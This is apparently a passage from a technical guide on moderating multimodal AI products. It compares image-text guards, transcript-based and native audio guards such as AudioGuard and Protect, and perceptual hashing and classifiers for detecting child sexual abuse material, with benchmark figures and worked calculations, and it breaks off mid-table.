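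Fine-tuning helps too, but it can increase false alarms on suspicious wording. Omni-UBench fine-tuned two models as guards on general safety data. Qwen3-Omni 30B's recall on SIUO rose from 37% to 49%. Its false alarms on ordinary questions fell from 12% to zero, but those on suspicious wording rose from 25% to 47%. MiniCPM-o 4.5's recall rose only from 12% to 17%, and its false alarms on suspicious wording rose from 4% to 19%.

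Training pairs made to be harmful only in combination may work better. SingGuard's developers created some by splitting a harmful request between image and text so that each half looked harmless. *ShieldVLM* (2025) describes a guard trained to reason about such cases, with a dataset of 2,100 items covering five ways the harm can arise. It reports that the guard outperformed existing moderation services. Neither result isolates the effect of the special pairs, which a builder could measure by training the same guard with and without them.

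Some misses come from where the decision threshold is set. Barrios and Barrios asked two small models a question about camera settings for photographing trains, once with a view from above a rail yard and once with a view from the track itself. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% for the first and 26.9% for the second. It ranked the scenes correctly but passed both, because neither reached 50%. For the two models that ranked such scenes best, a better threshold would have closed 32–45% of the gap between how often they ranked a pair correctly and how often they labelled a scene correctly. Comparing each picture's score with the scores of other pictures sent with the same request also improved accuracy on a test with several scenes per request. That could suit an app where many users ask the same question about their own photographs.

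Another approach compares what a model predicts from the text alone, from the image alone and from both. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* does this with the probabilities for the first word of the reply. It reduces them to four numbers describing how far the joint prediction departs from each single one, how far the two single ones agree, and whether combining them makes the model more certain. A detector trained only on ordinary questions then flags unusual patterns. It cut the success rate of unfamiliar attacks from over 90% to under 15%, while reducing usefulness by less than 3%. Those figures concern deliberate attacks, so they do not show how many ordinary pairs it would catch when the harm arises only from the combination. Irony also depends on a mismatch between picture and words, so an operator should check that the detector passes harmless jokes.

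Before relying on any of these remedies, an operator can write 50 groups of four image-text pairs, modeled on the bleach and inhaler example and using pictures and requests typical of the product. A group counts as correct only if all four verdicts are right. Random guessing would get about 6% of the groups right, and a guard that flags everything, passes everything or adds two separate scores would get none right. The operator can then run the same requests with a blank picture to see which verdicts depended on the image.

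## Moderating speech and other sound

An operator can moderate speech by transcribing it and giving the transcript to a text guard, or by using a native audio guard, which classifies the sound itself. A transcript keeps only the words, which is enough when someone asks aloud for instructions they could have typed, but not when the harm is in the voice or in a sound that is not speech.

### One spoken request, two procedures

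Suppose a user tells a voice assistant, "Send Daniel a message: I know where you live, see you tonight." This is probably a joke about a party if the user says it with a laugh, but it may be a threat if the user says it in a low, hostile voice.

In the transcription procedure, the software waits until the user stops talking, a speech recogniser converts the recording to text, and a text guard classifies the text. If the same sentence is spoken once as a joke and once as a threat, the guard receives identical text and cannot tell them apart.

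A native audio guard could tell them apart if its training covered tone. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple native guard from the company Emvo. It uses the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to convert 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 lists of numbers. The guard averages these lists, and a small network turns the average into a probability that the recording is harmful. A one-second shout contributes only 50 of the 1,500 lists to the average, so this design suits sustained speech better than brief sounds.

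In a live conversation, both procedures first detect when the user has finished speaking. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes a speech agent for group calls, reports a median of 0.22 seconds for this step. The table adds that delay to Ranjan and colleagues' timings on a mid-range graphics processor. The last row assumes a guard that writes 177 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second.

| Procedure | Time for the check | Verdict after the user's last word |
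|---|---|---|
| Native audio guard, direct verdict | 0.09–0.12 s | About 0.3 s |
| Transcript, then a small text classifier | 0.33–0.45 s | About 0.6 s |
| Native audio guard that reasons first | 1.77 s | About 2.0 s |

Jarvis takes another 0.70 to 0.95 seconds to turn the first text of a reply into audible speech. Even if the assistant starts its reply the moment the user's turn ends, the user hears nothing for at least 0.9 seconds. Both faster checks can finish in that time, so transcription need not slow the conversation. The reasoning guard would probably delay the reply.

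A text guard can also start before the user has finished speaking. Jarvis transcribes speech in steps of 1.12 seconds, and *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (2026) describes a version of Whisper that works on blocks of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 seconds. If speech continues to the end of the longest block, that system removes any word the cut may have damaged and transcribes it with the next block. Early verdicts are risky because the next words can change the meaning. "I know where you live" can sound like a threat until the speaker adds "so I'll bring the cake round." An operator can use the partial transcript to prepare a response, but wait for the full sentence before deciding whether to block it.

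An assistant's actions need a stricter rule than its replies. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes an assistant that predicts from a partial transcript which outside tool it will need and starts the tool while the user is still speaking. This is reasonable for a web search, because the software can discard the results. But the assistant should not send Daniel's message until the guard has returned its verdict.

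### What a transcript drops and what it gains

| What the transcript drops | Transcript | What the recording adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat in the voice | "See you tonight." | A slow, hostile delivery |
| Sarcasm | "Great work, as always." | A mocking tone |
| Apparent age | "I don't want to be here any more." | The speaker sounds like a child |
| Imitation of a real person | "Polling stations close at noon." | The voice of a well-known politician |
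| Sounds that are not speech | Nothing | Gunshots, breaking glass or a scream |

*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of 32,561 English clips labeled separately for harmful words and harmful delivery. Of the 16,232 harmful clips, 6,953 have harmful words only, 6,728 have harmful delivery only, and 2,551 have both. Even a perfect text guard working from a perfect transcript would therefore miss the clips with harmful delivery only, which make up 41% of the harmful clips.

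The share in ordinary traffic is likely to be much lower, because the researchers set out to collect such clips. Of the 32,561 clips, 19,745 come from existing speech collections. The researchers synthesised the other 12,816 by having a language model write harmless sentences and a speech generator perform them in voices chosen to sound harmful. Only the sarcasm, horror and sexual content categories consistently showed harm through delivery alone, and many operators would not want to block sarcasm.

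Transcribing speech gives an operator more guards to choose from. When Zhu and colleagues evaluated GuardReasoner-Omni, they compared it with a dozen text guards but only one other model that could accept audio. The operator can also apply one written policy to typed and spoken requests, and use a reasoning or policy-conditioned guard without waiting for an audio version.

A transcript also makes review easier because a moderator can search it for the words that broke the rule and quote them, even if the call lasted an hour. A score from a native guard may not show which part of the recording caused it. The operator still needs the recording for disputes about the transcript and complaints about tone.

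### How AudioGuard combines the two

In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (April 2026) describe a guard that runs both procedures on the same recording. They also describe a test for it, AudioSafetyBench, and based its taxonomy on the published policies of more than 20 audio platforms, including Spotify, Zoom, WhatsApp, Discord and Twitch. The taxonomy covers harmful speech, harmful sound events, misuse of a copied voice, and combinations of voice and words, such as a public figure's voice spreading misinformation.

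The researchers designed the test around four threat models, each of which places the guard at a different point:

| System | What the guard checks |
|---|---|
| Model that takes spoken input | The user's recording |
| Voice-cloning service | The sample recording, before the service copies the voice |
| Text-to-speech service | The generated speech, before delivery |
| Interactive voice agent | The user's speech and the agent's reply |

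AudioSafetyBench has 13,535 English items. The researchers also translated 1,350 of them into each of 16 other languages and generated new speech from the translations. Labels let an operator compare results by language, by type of voice (celebrity or imitated voices, and children's voices), and by application, such as podcasts, meetings, voice chat or live streams. The test includes harmless items that are hard to classify, such as sirens in films and news reports about crime.

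Most of the speech is synthetic. Language models wrote the lines, and speech generators converted them to audio in controlled voices. The researchers kept unsafe items only if ordinary transcript moderation had missed them, and discarded any item on which their three annotators disagreed. The test is therefore deliberately hard for moderation based on transcripts, but it contains few cases that people find ambiguous.

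AudioGuard has two parts that can run in parallel. SoundGuard is a small classifier on top of a network built to recognise speakers. It scores the recording for the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, for a child's voice, and for sounds such as gunfire, distress, forced entry and crashes. ContentGuard transcribes the recording with Whisper and passes the text to TextGuard, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, which labels it "safe" or assigns it one of 15 harm categories.

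Rules then combine the scores. A rule applies only if every score it names reaches its threshold:

rule applies if s₁ ≥ t₁ and s₂ ≥ t₂ and …

Suppose a rule blocks misinformation in a public figure's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. The rule blocks a clip that scores 0.8 for the voice and 0.7 for misinformation. If the misinformation score is 0.2, the rule does not apply, so a harmless impression can pass. An operator can change the rules without retraining either part, or use SoundGuard alone to screen samples for a voice-cloning service.

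The rules can only combine cues that the two parts detect. SoundGuard has no label for sarcasm or a threatening tone, so AudioGuard has no direct way to distinguish the two versions of Daniel's message. To distinguish them, the operator needs a guard trained on how words are spoken, such as the detector that Ba and colleagues trained on their own clips.

### AudioGuard against large audio models

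Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general-purpose audio-language models, which take sound and text and produce text. They asked each model to name the speaker, or answer "Child" or "Unknown Speaker", and to classify the content. The first two columns below show accuracy on AudioSafetyBench speech. The third shows average accuracy across seven test sets, with a response counted as correct only if both answers are right, where both apply.

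| System | Content | Voice | Both, average | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% | 87.1% | 1.42 s |
| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 3.25 s |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% | 67.2% | 2.54 s |
| Qwen3-Omni | 82.4% | 24.5% | 57.5% | 1.83 s |
| Gemma 3n | 80.1% | 19.4% | 52.4% | 0.82 s |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 52.3% | 23.5% | 49.9% | 1.04 s |

Gemini 3 classified the words almost exactly as well as AudioGuard. Nearly all of AudioGuard's lead on speech comes from recognising the voice, and the gaps are widest for celebrity voices. The comparison favours AudioGuard on celebrity voices because its developers trained it on a list of public figures, while a general-purpose model may have been trained not to name people from their voices. An operator with no rules about who is speaking has much less reason to choose AudioGuard over Gemini 3.

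On recordings without speech, AudioGuard was right 87.6% of the time and Gemini 3 74.9%. The published instructions for the audio-language models covered only the speaker and the content, with no place to report a sound event, so this gap may also overstate AudioGuard's advantage. The delays are not directly comparable either, because the researchers ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor but reached Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet.

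Some of the accuracy figures contradict each other. A system cannot get both answers right more often than it gets either one right, but on recordings made with the commercial speech generator ElevenLabs, AudioGuard's published accuracy is 89.0% for both answers and 79.0% for the voice alone. On another test set, Gemini 3's published accuracy is 90.0% for both and 72.3% for content. The results support a separate detector for voices and sound events, but the exact size of its advantage is uncertain.

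### Language, noise and accent

Kang and colleagues trained TextGuard only on English, and it improved in all 17 languages. Its F1 rose from 0.657 to 0.862 in English and by 13 to 17 points in each of the others:

| Language | Before training | After English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.657 | 0.862 |
| French | 0.547 | 0.692 |
| Spanish | 0.523 | 0.689 |
| Chinese | 0.462 | 0.621 |
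| Arabic | 0.431 | 0.584 |
| Hindi | 0.415 | 0.562 |

English data is thus a useful start for an operator with no labelled examples in other languages. But the gap between English and Hindi grew from 24 points to 30, so good results in English do not mean that a guard is adequate in other languages. The test used machine translation and generated speech, and the scores do not separate mistakes in translation, transcription and classification.

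Background noise had a smaller effect. When the researchers mixed noise into AudioSafetyBench speech, AudioGuard's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%. Training TextGuard on imperfect transcripts raised its accuracy on speech from 90.2% to 93.6%. The researchers made these transcripts by converting written examples to speech and back to text, which introduced typical recognition errors. A builder can do this inexpensively with an existing text dataset.

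Ranjan and colleagues put the usual word error rate on noisy speech at 8–12%. If 10% of words are wrong and the errors are independent, only 28% of 12-word requests are transcribed without a mistake. As with OCR, a single mistake, such as an extra zero in a payment, can change the guard's verdict. The guard also makes its own errors on top of those from transcription.

Native guards can also fail on noisy audio. VoiceSHIELD-Small missed 7 of 300 attacks on a voice assistant, 4 of which had heavy background noise. Its only false alarm among 647 harmless clips was on a clip with a non-native accent and two people talking at once. One clip is not enough to establish a bias, and Ranjan and colleagues did not document which accents their training data covers. They also warn that they used English studio recordings, which are much cleaner than telephone calls.

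Published accuracy figures for audio guards give little information about the effect of accents, so operators have to measure it themselves. They can use the same method as the comparison of typed and OCR text. Speakers with different accents read the same harmful and harmless sentences aloud, and the text guard classifies the script and each group's transcripts. If the guard's results differ between groups, the likely cause is transcription.

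### Protect: the same sentences typed and spoken

Protect, which the company FutureAGI described in October 2025, accepts text, images and sound. It has a separate adapter for each of four risks: toxicity, sexism, loss of privacy, and prompt injection (planting instructions that make a model disobey its operator). The developers could not find enough labelled audio, so they turned their written examples into speech. They used about 200 reference voices, varied the accent, emotion, speed and speaking style, and added background noise to some clips.

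*Protect* argues that transcription loses tone and emotion, but the guard cannot learn from its training data that tone can make a sentence harmful, because each clip has the same label as its written source, whether the voice is happy or angry. The guard does learn to find harmful words in varied speech, which is useful, but a good transcript could provide the same information.

The matching test sets do show how much accuracy the guard loses when it receives a sentence as sound. The table gives F1 on violations for the version that outputs only a verdict:

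| Risk | Typed | Spoken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 82.7 | 76.7 | 6.1 |
| Sexism | 92.7 | 91.8 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 69.3 | 60.4 | 8.9 |
| Prompt injection | 96.6 | 95.0 | 1.6 |

Privacy probably suffers most because the verdict can depend on a single name or number. The developers compared Protect with other guards only on text, so it is unclear whether a text guard would have done better on transcripts of the same recordings.

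One version of Protect gives its verdict first and an explanation afterwards. On audio, its median time to a verdict was 0.11 seconds, and 95% of verdicts took no more than 0.32 seconds. The full explanation took a median of 0.70 seconds.

### Scores fall on recorded human speech

Most tests of audio guards use speech synthesised from text, which is usually clear and well formed. MuTox (2024) consists of recorded human speech labelled for toxicity, and guards do far worse on it:

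| Model | Recorded speech (MuTox) | Synthesised speech |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard 7B | 43.7 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 30.8 | 78.8 |

These F1 scores come from Zhu and colleagues' OmniGuard paper. The second column uses a spoken version of WildGuardMix, a written test. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B shows a similar pattern, with 45.4 on MuTox and between 80.3 and 100 on four other audio sets. Its MuTox score was low even though its training data included MuTox examples.

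Recording quality is only one possible cause. MuTox tests whether a guard can detect toxic speech, while most of the other sets contain requests that an AI system should refuse. The share of harmful items may also differ, which affects F1. To isolate the effect of synthetic speech, a tester could ask people to read the WildGuardMix sentences aloud and run the same guard on the human and synthetic recordings. Until someone does this, an operator should not expect a score of 88 on synthetic speech to hold for real callers.

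GuardReasoner-Omni also scored lower on sound than on text, with 86.5 on the written requests in Aegis 2.0 and 80.3 on NVIDIA's audio safety set. The comparison is rough, but the audio set has the same number of items and appears to be a spoken version of the written requests. The six-point drop is close to Protect's drop on toxicity.

Harmless speech separates the guards more sharply. In their Omni-UBench test, Wang and colleagues used ordinary spoken questions from a collection called VoiceBench and harmful speech from two others:

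| Guard or model | Harmless questions passed | Harmful speech flagged, AIAH | Harmful speech flagged, SafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 63% | 99% | 95% |
| OmniGuard 7B | 98% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 100% | 93% |

In its current form, GuardReasoner-Omni would block 370 of every 1,000 harmless questions, too many for a voice assistant. OmniGuard would block only 20 but misses more harmful speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall balance.

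Wang and colleagues repeated their blank-picture check with silent recordings. MiniCPM-o 4.5 flagged none of the silent clips before they fine-tuned it as a guard and 96% of them afterwards, so the training had taught it to flag audio that contained no evidence of harm.

### Checking speech that the system generates

When an assistant writes its answer as text and then converts it to speech, the operator has an exact transcript. A text guard can check each sentence before the speech generator receives it, which avoids transcription errors and prevents the user from hearing anything the guard blocks. If users can choose or copy a voice, the operator still needs to check the audio, because an acceptable script may become harmful in a real person's voice.

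Some models produce speech directly, without first giving the software a finished text. The operator then has to transcribe or classify the output as it plays, and may have to stop an answer partway through. How much harmful speech gets out depends on three durations: the length w of each piece of audio the guard checks, the time c it needs to check it, and the time b that the software holds audio back before playing it. If the model generates speech at playing speed and the harm begins at the start of a piece, the user hears up to:

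harmful speech heard = w + c − b, or nothing if this is negative

Jarvis holds back 0.4 seconds of audio to smooth delivery. If a guard checked the audio in one-second pieces and took 0.1 seconds per check, the user would hear up to 0.7 seconds of harmful speech, or about two words. A check as slow as AudioGuard's 1.42 seconds would let through about 2 seconds. Holding back 1.1 seconds of audio would give the faster check time to block harmful speech before the user hears it, but would delay the start of every reply by another 0.7 seconds.

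Shorter pieces also reduce the gap, but they give the guard less context. A sentence may become harmful only with its last word, and a voice may be hard to identify from a fraction of a second. The guard should receive each new piece together with the preceding speech. When it returns "unsafe", the software has to stop the model and delete any audio waiting to play, or the user will keep hearing the answer after the block. The software can then play a fixed message.

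### What platforms and vendors state

The platform policies that Kang and colleagues collected define what users may say or broadcast. They are useful for writing an audio policy, but an operator cannot learn from a published rule against impersonation how a platform detects it or how often detection succeeds.

Vendors of voice guards are more specific about their methods. FutureAGI says Protect can block a request as soon as the verdict arrives and send the explanation to an audit log. Emvo recommends a threshold of 0.2 for general use and 0.15 or lower for financial transactions, and logging every raw score. It also advises sending scores between 0.4 and 0.6 to a person and using the guard as one layer among several. Both vendors' accuracy figures come from test sets rather than live calls, so a buyer should ask for results on recorded speech from a similar service.

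OpenAI's free moderation service covers only text and images, so a developer who uses it for a voice product has to transcribe the speech first.

### Choosing a transcript, a native guard or both

| Product | Start with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that answers spoken questions | Transcript and text guard | Native guard if the speaker's tone or apparent age should change the response |
| Voice chat in games | Transcript and a native guard trained on tone | Human review of disputed threats |
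| Podcast hosting | Transcript and text guard | Detector for imitated voices and harmful sounds |
| Voice-cloning service | Check of the voice in the sample recording | Text guard on every script |
| Text-to-speech with a few fixed voices | Text guard on the script | Occasional checks of the finished audio |
| Monitoring for gunshots or screams | Native detector for those sounds | Transcript if the recording contains speech |

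For a product that does not fit the table, the operator can take 100 recordings that moderators have judged harmful and give only the transcripts to a second group of reviewers. If those reviewers recognise the harm in 97 of them, a native guard could catch at most three more, and improving the transcription or the text guard would probably help more. If they recognise it in only 70, the operator can listen to the other 30 to learn whether it needs a detector for tone, voices or other sounds.

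## Matching known abuse images and scoring new ones

Operators use two dedicated tools to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Hash matching compares an upload with fingerprints of images that trained reviewers have verified as abuse. A CSAM classifier estimates how likely a new image is to show abuse. A general image guard is unsuitable because most developers cannot lawfully hold such images to train or test it, and sending a suspected image to another company's service creates another copy. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to its free moderation model.

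A hash match is strong evidence because a person has already judged the original image, but matching finds only copies of images on a list of known abuse images. A classifier can flag an image that nobody has seen, but its score is an estimate that a person has to check. Many services therefore use both. Runway, which makes AI video tools, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it checks all user uploads against lists of known CSAM and uses a classifier to detect unknown CSAM.

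Matching also reduces the number of people who have to look at the images. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, estimated that police staff in Australia see known material hundreds of thousands of times a year because software fails to recognise slightly altered copies.

### How PDQ makes a fingerprint

The oldest form of matching uses exact hashes such as MD5 and SHA-1, which are short codes computed from the bytes of a file. Identical files always have the same code, but saving a picture in another format changes the bytes and therefore the whole code, even though the picture looks the same. A perceptual hash is computed from the visible picture, so it changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image.

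PDQ is a perceptual hash that Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) released for anyone to use, together with a related method for video. The documentation of an open-source version on pkg.go.dev lists five steps:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to shades of grey.
3. Blur it and reduce it to 64 by 64 values.
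4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of light-and-dark wave patterns, and keep a 16-by-16 block of numbers for the broadest patterns.
5. Compare each of these 256 numbers with their median. Write 1 if the number is above the median and 0 otherwise.

The result is a fingerprint of 256 bits that records roughly where the picture is light and dark. Fine detail, which compression damages most, is gone by the fourth step. PDQ also gives each image a quality score. A photograph of a blank wall scores low because it has too few features for a reliable fingerprint.

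To compare two fingerprints, the software counts the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Here is an example with eight bits:

1 0 **1** 1 0 0 1 **0**

1 0 **0** 1 0 0 1 **1**

The distance is 2. With 256 bits, it can range from 0 to 256, and PDQ's documentation recommends treating two images as a match if the distance is 31 or less. Dalins and colleagues used 30. The median splits the bits into equal numbers of ones and zeros, so the distance between two good-quality images is nearly always even, and the two thresholds give almost the same results.

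### How likely unrelated images are to match

If every bit were a coin toss, two unrelated fingerprints would differ in 128 positions on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A distance of 31 is 12 standard deviations below that average. The exact chance of a match is the number of ways to choose 31 or fewer differing positions, divided by the number of possible patterns of difference:

P(match) = [C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256,31)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁸

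C(256,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of 256. A service that compared 4.5 billion images a day with a list of 100,000 fingerprints would make 450 trillion comparisons a day. At this rate, it would average less than one false match in a billion billion years.

Distances between the fingerprints of real images mostly match what coin tosses would produce, but not in the rare cases that matter here. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photographs. The average distance was exactly half the bits, and the standard deviation was 8.2 bits, close to the theoretical 8. But the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, whereas the closest of 50 million pairs of random fingerprints would differ in about 84. McKeown and Buchanan had removed only byte-for-byte duplicates, so that pair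 may have been two versions of one photograph, though a service would still have flagged it as a match.

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) roughly estimates the daily false alarms for a service the size of WhatsApp, with the same 4.5 billion images and 100,000 fingerprints. It uses much looser limits than the recommended one. The middle column below shows what random bits would produce under the same conditions.

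| Distance limit | False alarms per day, random bits | False alarms per day, estimated for real images |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | About 60 | About 1 million |
| 85 | About 19 million | About 130 million |
| 90 | About 500 million | About 1.6 billion |

The coin-toss model is wrong by a factor of about 3 at a limit of 90 and by a factor of more than 10,000 at 70. The error grows as the limit gets stricter, so the figure of 8 × 10⁻³⁸ is probably far too low for real images at a limit of 31. The figure is still a good reason to expect few false matches, but an operator should measure the actual rate on a large set of lawful images from its own service.

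Real images don't fit the model because photographs resemble one another. For example, portraits often show a head and shoulders against a plain background, so their light and dark areas fall in similar places. Dalins and colleagues found that certain bits were more often 1 than 0 within each collection they tested, particularly in the abuse material. This bias was weaker when they combined the collections.

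### Which copies PDQ recognises

Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten finished Australian police investigations, all of which officers had reviewed. They altered each image in several ways and compared the fingerprints before and after. When they changed only the file format, 99.96% of the copies had fingerprints within a distance of 30 from the original's, and about 95% had identical fingerprints. PDQ also recognised nearly all copies reduced to 256 pixels on the longer side, but it missed many of those reduced to 64 pixels.

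McKeown and Buchanan got similar results on 250,000 lawful photographs. Heavy compression changed the fingerprint by an average of 2.4 bits, enlargement by 6.1, and conversion to a small Windows preview by 18.5. All three averages are within the limit. Only 23% of the compressed copies had exactly the same fingerprint as the original, so the software needs to allow some difference.

Both studies found that PDQ was much less reliable when an edit changed more of what the viewer sees. One such edit caused PDQ to miss just over half of the copies in the police test, and others left copies with fingerprints almost as different from the original's as those of unrelated images. Individual images could also do much worse than the average. For nearly every kind of edit, each method McKeown and Buchanan tested produced a drastically different fingerprint for at least one image.

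An operator can catch some of these copies by raising the limit or storing extra fingerprints for each listed image. Dalins and colleagues calculated that the extra fingerprints would help with heavily altered copies only at a limit near 60, and warned of slower searches and more false matches. The classifier is a better backup because it does not depend on the fingerprint.

PDQ hashes took longer to compute than exact hashes, but both were fast. On a 2019 notebook computer, MD5, an exact hash, took at most 0.02 seconds for 90% of files, while PDQ finished within about 0.08 seconds for most files. An operator can therefore run the exact hash first and use PDQ only on the files it doesn't match.

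### PhotoDNA and the hash lists

Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the most widely used perceptual hash for CSAM. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an analysis of what companies disclose about child exploitation, found that nearly all the organisations it surveyed scanned uploads with a perceptual hash, typically PhotoDNA. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that receives US reports of CSAM, uses PhotoDNA together with MD5 and SHA-1.

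| | Exact hash (MD5, SHA-1) | PDQ | PhotoDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Bytes of the file | Broad pattern of light and dark | Visible features of the picture |
| Recognises resized or recompressed copies | No | Usually | Usually |
| Access | Anyone | Anyone | Organisations that sign a licence |

PhotoDNA's licence has limited public testing. McKeown and Buchanan left PhotoDNA out of their comparison because they could not readily obtain it. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* reports tests on 160,000 images but leaves the choice of threshold to users, since a stricter threshold reduces false alarms at the expense of missing more altered copies.

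Researchers disagree about how well these methods withstand deliberate attack. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* describes PhotoDNA and PDQ as vulnerable to images built to cause a false match or avoid a true one. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash notably robust when the attacker could only submit images and observe the results. It also found that attackers had little success reconstructing images from their hashes. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* raises more concern about reconstruction, because a hash that contained enough of the picture might itself be illegal to hold. Operators should protect hash lists as carefully as other sensitive evidence.

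Matching software needs a list of verified images to check against. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, notes that some suppliers provide only the software or only the list. NCMEC offers lists of known CSAM, other exploitative images and AI-generated CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, offers a matching service to eligible small companies. The operator receives hashes, so it never has to hold the images.

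### Two ways to score a new image

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of classifier for images that are not on any list of known abuse images. One is trained on confirmed CSAM. The other combines a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, so its developers don't need abuse images.

The combined method can fail when either part lacks the evidence it needs, for example when a child's face is not visible. A classifier trained on confirmed material can use a wider range of signs. François and colleagues report that buyers usually cannot find out which method a vendor uses, let alone its error rates. In April 2026 they counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. Safer, from the nonprofit Thorn, and Google's Content Safety API accounted for most of the use platforms had disclosed.

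They called for model cards, short documents that describe how developers trained a model, how well it performs and where it fails. Such cards were already common for other AI models, but developers of child safety tools had legal reasons not to share test data, and nobody wanted to be the first to publish imperfect results.

### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI published a model card for a CSAM image classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, connected the classifier to its review tool at launch, so it has an interest in the classifier's success.

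NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. The classifier scores each image for the likelihood of CSAM and separately indicates whether any such material may be AI-generated. This second signal can help reviewers decide what to look at first, since a photograph may show a child who is in danger now. It cannot rule out the involvement of a real child, because people also use image generators to alter photographs of real children.

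OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline, on labelled images held out from training, and online, on images users had uploaded. The offline results cover photographs and AI-generated images, with breakdowns by age, race and sex. ROOST notes the card's warning that precision on such a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, where abusive images are a much smaller share.

For the online evaluation, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also stated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. These are the same result expressed in two ways. If the old tool flagged 100 images, the new one flags 52. With A abusive images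 in both groups, the change in precision is:

(A / 52) / (A / 100) = 100 / 52 ≈ 1.9

Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520, including about the same 200, so precision would rise from 20% to 38%. Reviewers would look at 320 harmless images instead of 800, which would considerably reduce their work and distress. But this comparison doesn't measure recall, because the results would be the same if both tools had missed another 100 abusive images.

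The images came from ChatGPT, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), and other services may get different results. Three companies also tried the classifier before its release:

| Partner | Published result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision among the highest scores |
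| invideo AI, a video generator | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to action |
| SafetyKit, a moderation company | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall on one kind of material |

The three percentages are not comparable. The 72% excludes lower-scoring images, where false alarms are probably more common, and the 25% depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier. An operator needs to test precision at the threshold it will use.

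The card also reports that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. A service that accepts video should not assume that scoring separate frames will work as well as scoring still images.

### Lower detection for images tagged as Black

The largest weakness published so far concerns race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

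Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test images resemble real ones, the system may leave Black children less protected. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect the company to investigate its causes and show improvement. François, one of the commentary's writers, is ROOST's founding president, so the praise is not fully independent, but the criticism is specific and the published numbers support it.

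Nobody can yet tell whether competing classifiers are better, because their makers publish no such figures. Tools trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, may have different gaps. The racial tags are also crude. As Rodriguez and colleagues point out, US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so a breakdown by skin tone might show more clearly what the classifier fails to recognise.

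Hash matching does not automatically correct the problem, because an image reaches a hash list only after somebody finds and verifies it. If classifiers miss more images of Black children, fewer of those images may reach reviewers and then the lists. Images can also reach the lists through reports from users and hotlines, which do not depend on a classifier's score.

An operator could lower the threshold for all images, but not only for those of Black children, because that would require another model to guess the race of everyone in every upload. It is better to ask the vendor for results by group at several thresholds and, if there are enough reviewers to handle the extra flags, choose a threshold that gives acceptable recall for the worst-served group.

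François and colleagues propose a way to compare vendors without giving them abuse images. An organisation such as NCMEC would keep a verified test set on a secure server, developers would submit their models, and the server would return only the results for each group and type of material. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent tests.

### What generated images change

Hash matching works well when the same images circulate for years, but an image generator can make any number of new images that aren't on any hash list. NCMEC's list of AI-generated CSAM helps once people start sharing copies of a verified image, but hash matching will still miss the first upload. Hash matching has the same problem when it checks a generator's own output, since almost every picture is new.

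The effect on a combined system can be large. Suppose people upload 1,000 abusive images, and hash matching finds 95% of those already on a list. The classifier then checks the rest. The table uses the detection rates from OpenAI's card for images tagged as Black and for the other group with the lowest rate. All other numbers are invented.

| | 900 known, 100 new | 400 known, 600 new |
|---|---|---|
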